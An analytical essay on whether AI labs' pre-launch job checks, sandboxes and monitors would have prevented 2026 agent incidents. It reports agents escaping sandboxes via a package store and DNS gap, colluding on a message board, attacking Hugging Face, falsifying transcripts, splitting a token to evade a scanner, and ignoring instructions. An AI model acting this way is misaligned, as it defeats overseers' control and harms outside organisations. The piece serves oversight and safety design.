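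For frontier training, this makes `outbound_network` a fixed value instead of a choice. The researcher in the 64-GPU example wouldn't need to declare her network access correctly, because no approval could enable it. Reviewers would have one fewer kind of exception to assess. The rule is much simpler than a hold that depends on four conditions.

However, the internal stores that would supply her agent's software packages can become a way out if they fetch new material from outside. This is presumably why the September guidelines single out an internet cache as something to attack in tests. An offline environment also makes some research harder. An agent trained only on stored copies of websites may do worse on live ones, and a laboratory has to measure this somewhere else.

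### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the suppliers

The other laboratories' plans mostly concern whole models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes who decides what to do when a model looks dangerous. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to company leaders and a board committee. These decisions can set the capability tier that a scheduler enforces, but they don't determine which jobs the scheduler should hold.

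Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents comes closer to a control on individual work, but its counts of flagged transcripts don't show whether a flag can stop a job. The Next Web reports that Anthropic defended its safeguards in August with a 186-page risk report, which is too long to write for each experiment.

Suppliers are building similar tools for other companies. At the end of September, Nvidia introduced an open-source platform with controls to keep agents inside their sandboxes. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and others have developed ways to shut agents down. A smaller laboratory might buy such a tool instead of building its own, but it would still have to route every job through the tool and stop researchers from starting engines outside it.

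OpenAI has described Control Room in detail, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may have built as much without announcing it. Laboratories have a good security reason to keep some details private, but publishing how many jobs their rules cover and how often those rules stop a job would not help an attacker much.

### What outsiders have checked

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out before most of these changes took effect. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They mainly examined how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable the monitoring. They found a number of new vulnerabilities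 and wrote a 61-page internal report on their findings for OpenAI.

This is much better evidence than a company announcement, but it covers only the system as it stood on July 21, not the August rules, the offline environment or Control Room. OpenAI had also been running the earlier system without knowing about the vulnerabilities, which is another reason for a further check.

The many press reports on Control Room add little confirmation because they mostly repeat OpenAI's post. Diario TI says OpenAI's figures have no independent validation. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system to end jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop.

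OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related system, a monitor that pauses long agent sessions. The company made the first version deliberately conservative, then adjusted it to "reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards". So there were enough false stops to be worth reducing, but the company does not give their rate before or after the adjustment.

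Outsiders may also have limited legal grounds to demand such figures. OpenAI's framework for meeting Californian and EU law covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal risks from models that circumvent oversight. A rule about which research jobs need monitoring may therefore exist only as company policy. OpenAI said in August that it would collect the new safeguards in its Preparedness Framework, which would at least give outsiders one document to check them against.

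The effect on research speed is easier to see but no easier to measure. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and paused training again in September. Yet by the company's own figures, experiments per active experimenter reached a record that summer. The restrictions may have affected only a small part of the research, or researchers may have switched to work that the rules allowed. The average could also hide some of the delay, because a researcher whose jobs were all on hold might not count as an active experimenter.

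## Would such checks have prevented the incidents of 2026?

Checks on job settings would probably have passed the jobs behind both of OpenAI's incidents, because the settings were correct and the fault lay elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's incidents would have been easier to prevent, since a test connection from the right machine would have shown that a supposedly closed network was open. All of these incidents left signs once the agents were running, but some went unread for months, and staff saw others and let the work continue.

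### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But agents left one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

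The agents got out through an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had set it up so that sandboxes could install packages without contacting public websites, but the store itself needed internet access to fetch them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
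| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in the package store |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the disallowed access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
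| July 4–6 | The store crashes and monitoring raises an alert; staff discover the compromise, block the routes they know about and rebuild the store |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 19–21 | Another security alert, after those of June 27 and July 5, leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation, connect it to Hugging Face and disclose the incident |

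With the tags from the earlier examples, plus one for monitoring, an ExploitGym job would have looked something like this:

```
work             = "evaluation"
tools            = "on"
classifiers      = "off"
outbound_network = "closed"
monitor          = "off"
```

The hold for unscreened agents applies only when the network is open, so it would have let this job run. Measuring the network instead of trusting the tag would have given the same result, because the sandboxes had no direct connection.

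The rule for critical models is stricter and requires classifiers to be on. But ExploitGym measures what a model can do without them, so a laboratory with that rule would have to make an exception. The six-week exception for the imaginary cyber evaluation team would suit this job, since it allows classifiers to be off as long as the network is closed. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. They would presumably have flagged the assigned work too, so the test could not have been run and the incident would not have happened.

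A better rule would look at what a job can reach indirectly:

```
if job.tools == "on" and job.classifiers == "off"
   and any(s.internet_access for s in services_reachable_from(job)):
    hold(job, reviewer = safety_rota.on_duty)
```

This rule needs an up-to-date map of every shared service and its connections. It would have held the ExploitGym jobs, along with jobs from every other unscreened agent that needed to install a package. Most reviewers would probably then have released the ExploitGym jobs, because OpenAI had chosen the arrangement partly for security and the way out depended on flaws that nobody had reported. After May 26 reviewers would have had a good reason to keep holding the jobs, but only if the team that noticed the internet access had recorded it where reviewers would look.

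A monitoring rule is the most likely to have helped. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools. If the requirement OpenAI introduced in August had already been in place as a submission rule, it would have blocked an unmonitored ExploitGym job until somebody turned monitoring on. The rule could not have detected the weakness in the package store, but software would have been monitoring the agents' work when they found it.

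A lineage record might also have helped. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when their tools failed, and some received rewards for it. If staff had marked that run as having an unresolved containment failure, a rule could have held any later job that used its checkpoints.

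Unsolved tasks were another warning sign. Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. Capping the output for each attempt at an unsolved task might therefore have stopped many of those agents before they looked for another way to pass. But a cap would make the test less informative, because the unsolved tasks are the ones that could reveal a new skill.

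### The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the breach. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but attack-like behaviour may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skill.

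Stopping the run that day would have ended the activity about a week earlier, but it might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI intervened on July 5 and closed the routes that staff knew about, but the new agents found others and were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI already had some of the information that might have led to a longer pause. A team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and the responders in June had found the message board. OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response weren't aware that the board existed or that the agents' messages were significant. Software could have helped by linking each alert to the evaluation, model and services involved, then holding new jobs until somebody had closed every alert. Whoever approved the restart on July 7 would then have had the reports from May, June and July in one place.

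On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. Finding every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but it found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on July 29. A complete lineage record linked to running jobs should have revealed that checkpoint on the first day.

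OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10, about two days after they regained internet access. That would have left enough time if staff had responded as they did on July 19, but not if they had responded as they did on June 27. (The August rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false is meant to prevent a repeat of June.)

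The claim also covers only Hugging Face. On July 9, agents had already taken control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, so paging someone on July 10 would have been too late for that customer.

### An open network on a partner's machines

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for tests in which a model had unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The earliest incidents dated from April. In one incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

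The machines belonged to test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber evaluations. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet. The person who wrote the job's configuration would have set `outbound_network = "closed"` and believed it was correct.

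The false statement also misled all three models, which initially treated the real organisations as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. A check that looked up every company name in the scenario could have found this before launch.

Neither reading the job's configuration nor measuring the firewall of Anthropic's own cluster would have revealed the open network. From inside the cluster, a job that uses a partner's machines appears to connect to one approved address. The partner's outgoing connections start on the partner's network, where Anthropic's firewall can't detect them.

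But the agent had to be able to run commands on those machines, so a check could have used the same access:

```
before_start:
    for machine in evaluation.machines:
        if machine.can_reach(outside_test_address):
            stop("This test requires a closed network, but the network is open.")
```

The check takes seconds and would probably have caught this fault, because the agents could use the open connection without breaking anything. Anthropic similarly says that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations would have helped. The developer needs the partner's permission to run the check, and has to run it from every machine that the agent could use. If the partner runs it and sends back the result, the developer is relying on a declared field again.

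Monitoring would also have helped, since the evidence was in transcripts that Anthropic already kept. The company began its review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Software can search every transcript for connections to outside addresses while the job runs, which is much more effective than reading a small random sample. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

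A rule that permits network access doesn't specify what an agent may do with it. OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations describes a test in which UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, deliberately gave agents open internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated target. UK AISI said a possible contributing cause was that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. A pre-launch check could require such instructions for every job with an open network, but it couldn't ensure that they were clear or that the agent would follow them.

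eWeek mentions that Meta has also disclosed incidents in which its models accessed real organisations during evaluations. A mention that brief doesn't establish what was misconfigured, so it can't show whether a check before launch would have worked.

### The run of September 20

OpenAI's next incident came after it had strengthened its network controls. On September 20, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

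This job would have passed every rule discussed so far, because its network was closed as far as anyone knew and monitoring was on. A simple test connection would also have missed the gap, because the web proxy blocked the agent's own direct attempt to reach the chatbot. Somebody would have had to test DNS separately. OpenAI's later attack tests found new paths to the internet, which suggests that a more thorough attack test before September might have found this gap.

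OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. The second appears to have held, since The Insider reports that OpenAI credits its monitor with detecting the incident.

Stopping the run was harder, because the automatic stop failed and staff hesitated. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rules allowed. The total delay was longer, because that figure excludes the time between the agent's first message to the chatbot and the reviewer's acknowledgement.

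The agent did much less damage than the agents in July. It sent 18 more questions after a successful test, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Training against the behaviour hadn't been enough either, since the reward for this run already penalised it.

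### Which faults were visible, and when?

| Case | Visible before launch | Visible only while running | What staff did with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Missing monitoring; tasks that no model had solved | Messages between agents; the way out through the package store | Let the evaluation continue on June 27; repaired the store and resumed in July |
| Anthropic, April to July | The open network, but only from the partner's machines | Attacks on real organisations | There was no alert until the review in July |
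| OpenAI, September 20 | Nothing in the job's settings | Messages to an outside chatbot | Stopped the run about 2.5 hours after acknowledging the alert |

June 27 is the clearest example of people overriding an alert, because they investigated it and decided to let the work continue. On September 20, people hesitated because an automatic system had not done what they expected.

The boundary between the first two columns depends on how thoroughly someone looks for flaws. The gap in DNS filtering and the flaws in the package store existed before the September run started. Someone might have found them by attacking the environment, though not by reading a configuration file.

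A laboratory can't do this for every job, but it doesn't have to, because thousands of jobs may share one environment. It could test each environment after every change and have the scheduler enforce the result:

```
if job.tools == "on" and env(job).last_attack_test < env(job).last_change:
    hold(job, reviewer = safety_rota.on_duty)
```

This rule would have delayed the evaluations that OpenAI resumed on July 7, the day after it rebuilt the package store, until somebody had tested the new version. It would also have required a test of Irregular's machines before Anthropic used them, if Anthropic had listed them as part of the environment. The rule might not have caught the September gap. It would have required a test, because OpenAI had been strengthening the environment since July, but if that test had missed DNS, the run could still have started because the environment had recently passed.

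### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all the public details of these incidents come from the companies whose controls failed. Their admissions are fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing the decision of June 27, and Anthropic had little to gain by reporting break-ins that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed (Anthropic had not yet made contact with the third). Claims that a newer safeguard would have worked deserve more caution, since they make the company look better and outsiders can't easily test them.

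The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best independent evidence about July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model credits.

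Wijk and colleagues confirm the scale of the attack but differ from OpenAI on its motive. OpenAI emphasizes that agents looked for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. Even an honest company summary can therefore miss something that an outsider would notice in the same records.

But the investigation can't settle most of the questions about checks. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's handling of the alerts and its planned improvements were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or try to confirm its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important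 to their conclusions except where noted.

Some of the investigators' evidence does bear on the claim about earlier paging. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the message board and about attacking outside systems, so a monitor reading it would have had plenty to flag. However, about 7% of the transcripts were partly falsified, because agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but it is a good reason to compare transcripts with firewall and sandbox records.

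OpenAI has also tested some safeguards on old cases. Its automatic review of commands, run on transcripts from the July incident, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In the replay test of its monitor for long-running agents, OpenAI found that the monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards had, and judged everything it missed to be of low severity. These tests are better evidence than a bare claim, but a company should be able to detect an incident it has already studied closely. The September detection is more persuasive because the incident was new, though OpenAI is again the only source.

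*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for writing in its summary that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the full report that they "could" have. The difference matters for June 27, because only "should" implies that OpenAI made a mistake. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post of METR's findings, wants neutral investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has after a crash.

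METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A review of the paging claim could be quite simple. Outsiders could feed the transcripts from July 8 to July 10 to OpenAI's monitor in the order the agents produced them, and note when it first raised an alert. They would also need to run the monitor on ordinary cyber evaluations from the same week, because a monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have raised that alert too, and staff might have dismissed it as they did in June.

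## Which research risks do the checks miss?

Automatic checks miss risks that depend on what data means, what an experiment produces or how several jobs fit together. A rule compares a job's fields with a condition, but a job with ordinary values in every field can still produce a dangerous model or idea. More tags help only if somebody knows before the job runs what to write in them.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

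In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then answered unrelated questions by expressing a willingness to kill people, a desire to preserve itself and goals such as taking over the world. None of this was in the training data. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

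The effect depended on what the examples meant. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Suppose a researcher submits all three versions as jobs, using a model with 32 billion parameters:

| | Secure code | Insecure code | Insecure code for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `work` | `training` | `training` | `training` |
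| `data_class` | `internal` | `internal` | `internal` |
| `tools` | `off` | `off` | `off` |
| `outbound_network` | `closed` | `closed` | `closed` |
| GPU time, at 300 tokens per example | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Broad misalignment in the 2025 study | No | Yes | No |

None of the earlier rules would hold any of these jobs. A scanner for security flaws would stop the second job, but it would also stop the harmless third. It would also miss other datasets with the same effect, such as bad medical or financial advice.

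Even knowing the exact dataset isn't enough to predict the result. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each open model once on secure code and once on insecure code with the same settings. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B showed a clear effect with one random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) and no significant effect with another.

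Schreiber and Goldstein consider the misalignment avoidable because it tends to appear late in training. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, then became much more misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

A laboratory could test every new checkpoint and leave its capability tier at `unknown` until the results are in. Schreiber and Goldstein's test, for example, has the model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each. At 200 tokens per answer and 1,000 tokens a second, one GPU could generate the answers in under three minutes.

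These results need careful reading. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a matching model trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, and an ordinary experiment has no such comparison. The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. In the original study, it was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards and 6% on 48 chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the rates depend on which model judges the answers and where the thresholds are set. They tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

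A laboratory could also run the wrong test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with risky financial advice, but a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests gave no strong signal. The model had started giving harmful answers to harmless questions, while its answers to harmful questions had barely changed.

Rao and colleagues also doubt that the effect is as robust as earlier work claimed. In their first runs, 40 examples of good advice quickly restored the model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched the lengths, the model no longer resisted the second round. This is a reason to be less alarmed by any single result, but it makes a rule harder to write, because a detail as minor as answer length can change what a model learns.

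### A change of sign

In an older example from chemistry, a small company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program, MegaSyn, that proposed molecules for new drugs. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins set it to look for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, including VX and other known weapons. The team published a commentary on the experiment in 2022.

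The usual program penalised predicted toxicity, and this version rewarded it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes the alteration as little more than a change of sign. In simplified form:

```
score = usefulness - toxicity     # searches for medicines
score = usefulness + toxicity     # searches for poisons
```

On a cluster, this would be a small data-processing job with no agent and no need for the internet. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes that the team used publicly available data, so an honest `data_class` tag would be `public`. The configuration file's fingerprint would differ from yesterday's, as it would for any new experiment. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

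Nobody synthesised or tested these substances, so the experiment did not show that anyone could make them, and the toxicity figures were predictions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) dismissed the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre". The critics may well be right about the danger, but a rule that inspects job fields couldn't have helped either way, because the job had the same fields as legitimate drug research.

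### What a model learns on the way

Some risks arise only after a job starts. During one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later attempts.

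OpenAI says that infrastructure faults and small configuration errors make it difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. When the company later reviewed the reasoning of the agents in one run behind the Hugging Face incident, it found that they had probed out of bounds more often as training went on. The configuration file did not change during the run, so checking it would not have revealed the increase.

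A rule could pause a run when the rate of probing passes a limit, and OpenAI says it is introducing thresholds based on severity. This works only if the monitor checks many attempts. If probing rises from one in 1,000 attempts to three in 1,000, a random sample of 200 attempts will contain no probing 82% of the time at the old rate and 55% at the new one. With 10,000 attempts, the expected counts are 10 and 30, which are easy to tell apart.

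A check can also miss a rise in serious unauthorised messages between agents if it counts all unauthorised messages together. In the same review, the overall rate stayed roughly flat, while the rate of more serious messages, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

Tests before deployment can miss such behaviour because they are too short. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures that its existing evaluations had missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the company asked the model to improve a public speed record for training a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The instructions for the record said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those instructions instead and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, where earlier models had given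 up. A test that ended after half an hour would have missed the escape.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, then restored limited use under closer monitoring. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That seems right, so the first run that shows a new behaviour has to take place where it can do little damage.

Some behaviour that develops during training shows up in machine measurements. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*, a trade press article, mentions an agent called ROME that opened hidden network tunnels during training and used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Comparing GPU activity with the declared work might detect mining, but it would not detect an agent looking for administrator rights, because the GPU would still be running the same model.

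### When the finding is the hazard

A compute cap limits what a laboratory can do with its machines, and storage permissions limit who can copy a model, but neither stops a researcher from remembering what she found. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spreads. In AI research, this might be a cheap way to remove a model's refusals or a training method that sharply reduces the compute needed to teach a model to hack.

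A harmless case involving OpenAI's long-running model shows how quickly a method can spread. The model's GitHub submission contained a new schedule for reducing the learning rate near the end of training. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Had the method been dangerous, closing the submission would not have undone its spread. A laboratory could use lineage records to find every checkpoint on its own systems that descended from a stolen model, but no comparable record exists of who has read about a method.

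A laboratory can restrict who sees the results of research that looks for a dangerous method. The job could write its scores and output to storage that only a few named people can open, and the launcher could turn off the plots that the experiment tracker normally shows to the whole team. The job's logs need the same restrictions because they also contain the finding.

The checks work only when people expect the finding. A researcher who finds a way to disable a model's refusals while studying something else may have posted the plot to a team channel before she understands it, and no form field would have warned her. She needs to know whom to tell and to feel free to stop, as Urbina and Ekins did when they decided not to narrow down their list of potentially toxic molecules or test any of them. They later published a warning without operational details, though readers could still learn from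 it that the search works.

With some dangerous knowledge, somebody can still intervene after a person has learned it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that screening orders for synthetic DNA may be more robust than relying on models to refuse, because a would-be attacker still needs physical material. A cheap method for removing refusals has no comparable supplier to check, since anyone with a GPU and a downloadable model could use it.

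### Laptops, partners and pairs of jobs

A scheduler can apply rules only to jobs submitted to it. Urbina's six-hour run on a Mac would not have appeared in any queue, and neither would a job on a GPU rented with a personal card. Storage permissions can keep the laboratory's own model weights off such machines, but researchers can download public models and data anywhere.

A partner's systems have their own rules, and a check of the paperwork may not reveal what it leaves out. According to OpenAI, the instructions for the UK AISI test named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. Software that checked whether the instructions included limits would have passed the task, even though they had no rules for internet use.

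Steps that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a pathogen's genome and then searches a database of antibiotic resistance. Biologists routinely do both, and a filter that examines one request at a time may pass each, but together they could be steps towards a more dangerous organism.

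An agent can split up a forbidden action on purpose. While OpenAI's long-running model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions, a scanner blocked it for using an access token, a kind of password. The model cut the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never had a whole token to detect. The model wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

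Comparing every job with every other quickly becomes unmanageable. A laboratory that runs 20,000 jobs a day has about 200 million pairs of jobs, so a check that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce 200 false alarms a day. If 500 researchers each submit 40 jobs, comparing only jobs with the same owner reduces the number of pairs to 390,000. But the check would then miss a dangerous combination split between two colleagues, or between two agents with different owners. Dangerous combinations can also have three or more parts, spread over months.

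### Why no checker can be right about all code

Even a checker with access to every line of a job's code could not always determine what the code will do. Suppose somebody wrote a program, `is_safe`, that examined any other program and always answered correctly whether it would ever leak a file. Take any program P that leaks nothing itself, and build this:

```
run(P)
leak_a_file()
```

The combined program leaks a file only if P finishes. A correct answer from `is_safe` would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every P, so `is_safe` can't exist.

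Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result. Under the theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't cover the text of the code. It is easy to check whether a job contains the command `sleep infinity`, but impossible in general to decide whether an arbitrary job will do nothing useful forever. SpikeLab's check has this gap, so a loop of one-minute sleeps gets past it.

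Checking code before it runs involves a compromise. The check can block everything it can't prove safe, which on a research cluster would include most new code. It can allow everything it can't prove dangerous. Or the laboratory can accept only programs simple enough to check.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it covers all possible programs with no limit on time or memory, and most real jobs are easier to analyze than the worst case. A 48-hour limit also ensures that every job stops. To learn what else a job would do, the laboratory could run it for 48 hours in a sealed copy of the cluster, but that would mean running the full experiment, with just as much compute, and the job might behave differently with a real network.

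The theorem doesn't explain the insecure-code case either. That training program certainly finishes, and its code does what it appears to do. Researchers lack a theory of what a network will learn from 6,000 examples, and a perfect code checker wouldn't supply one.

### Fixed forms for jobs

If arbitrary code is too hard to check, a laboratory can stop accepting arbitrary code for routine work. A researcher would fill in a form, and a reviewed program would do the rest:

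```
form "fine-tune":
    program       = reviewed version, no edits
    base_model    = any checkpoint in tier "standard"
    dataset       = any entry in the reviewed list
    steps         = at most 5,000
    tools         = "off"
```

Each line is a comparison or a lookup, so the scheduler can check the form completely. Ekins suggested something similar for drug design, an online service that generates only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limits who can use it and how many molecules they can request. A user of such a service could not change the sign of the toxicity term, because the term would not be on the form. (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation of this kind could be premature without evidence that the technology made weapons easier to build.)

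But even when the program is fixed, the data can vary. The insecure-code experiment fits the form above unless the dataset's reviewer understood what a model would learn from it, and before 2025 few people would have guessed this. The form also excludes a lot of real research. The researcher who wanted to score bug fixes in a new way had to change the program, because the scoring was her experiment. If 70% of 20,000 daily jobs fit a form, 6,000 don't, and those probably include most of the unusual ones.

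Sandboxes and firewalls restrict what code can reach rather than how people write it. They also avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because a firewall can block a connection when a program tries to open it, without predicting whether the program ever will. This is a good reason to put the strictest rules in sandboxes and firewalls, but they do nothing about an unsafe result that stays inside the sandbox.

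### Language models as readers of plans

A language model can read an experiment's whole plan, its code and a sample of its data, so it can respond to their meaning, which a rule about tags can't do. The published figures are encouraging for finding facts but weaker for judging risk.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested safety systems for research agents on 240 high-risk tasks in six fields, including chemistry and medicine. Four language models rejected at most 2% of the tasks with no safety system, 85% to 90% with an existing system called SafeScientist, and 92% to 95% with the team's own SciTrace, which carries warnings from one stage of a project to the next. SciTrace also identified 78.8% of the dangerous sequences of tool use that SafeScientist's monitor had missed.

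All 240 tasks were high-risk, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the test couldn't measure false alarms. When dangerous jobs are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate, so we can't tell from these results whether such a reader would be usable on a cluster. The four models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, which may detect more risks and raise fewer false alarms.

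Medical researchers have compared models with human judges more directly, by having both assess whether flaws in a study's design are likely to have biased its results. Assessing bias is different from assessing whether an experiment is dangerous, but both require judgment about a written plan. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 65% to 70% of cases. Human reviewers agree with one another about 80% of the time at best, according to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, and some pairs agree much less.

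Language models may also make more errors on the riskier research plans. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* found that models did worse on studies with a higher risk of bias. They did poorly when the text left something out, and they missed context that specialists take for granted. A hurried or evasive research plan would have the same gaps. The models were stricter than people, so the study suggests using them as a second or third reviewer.

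Someone can also write a research plan that deliberately misleads its reader. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used models to turn legitimate research into harmful proposals that kept the tone and structure of ordinary academic work. It also found systematic differences in how models judged proposals, so a verdict may depend on which model reads the plan.

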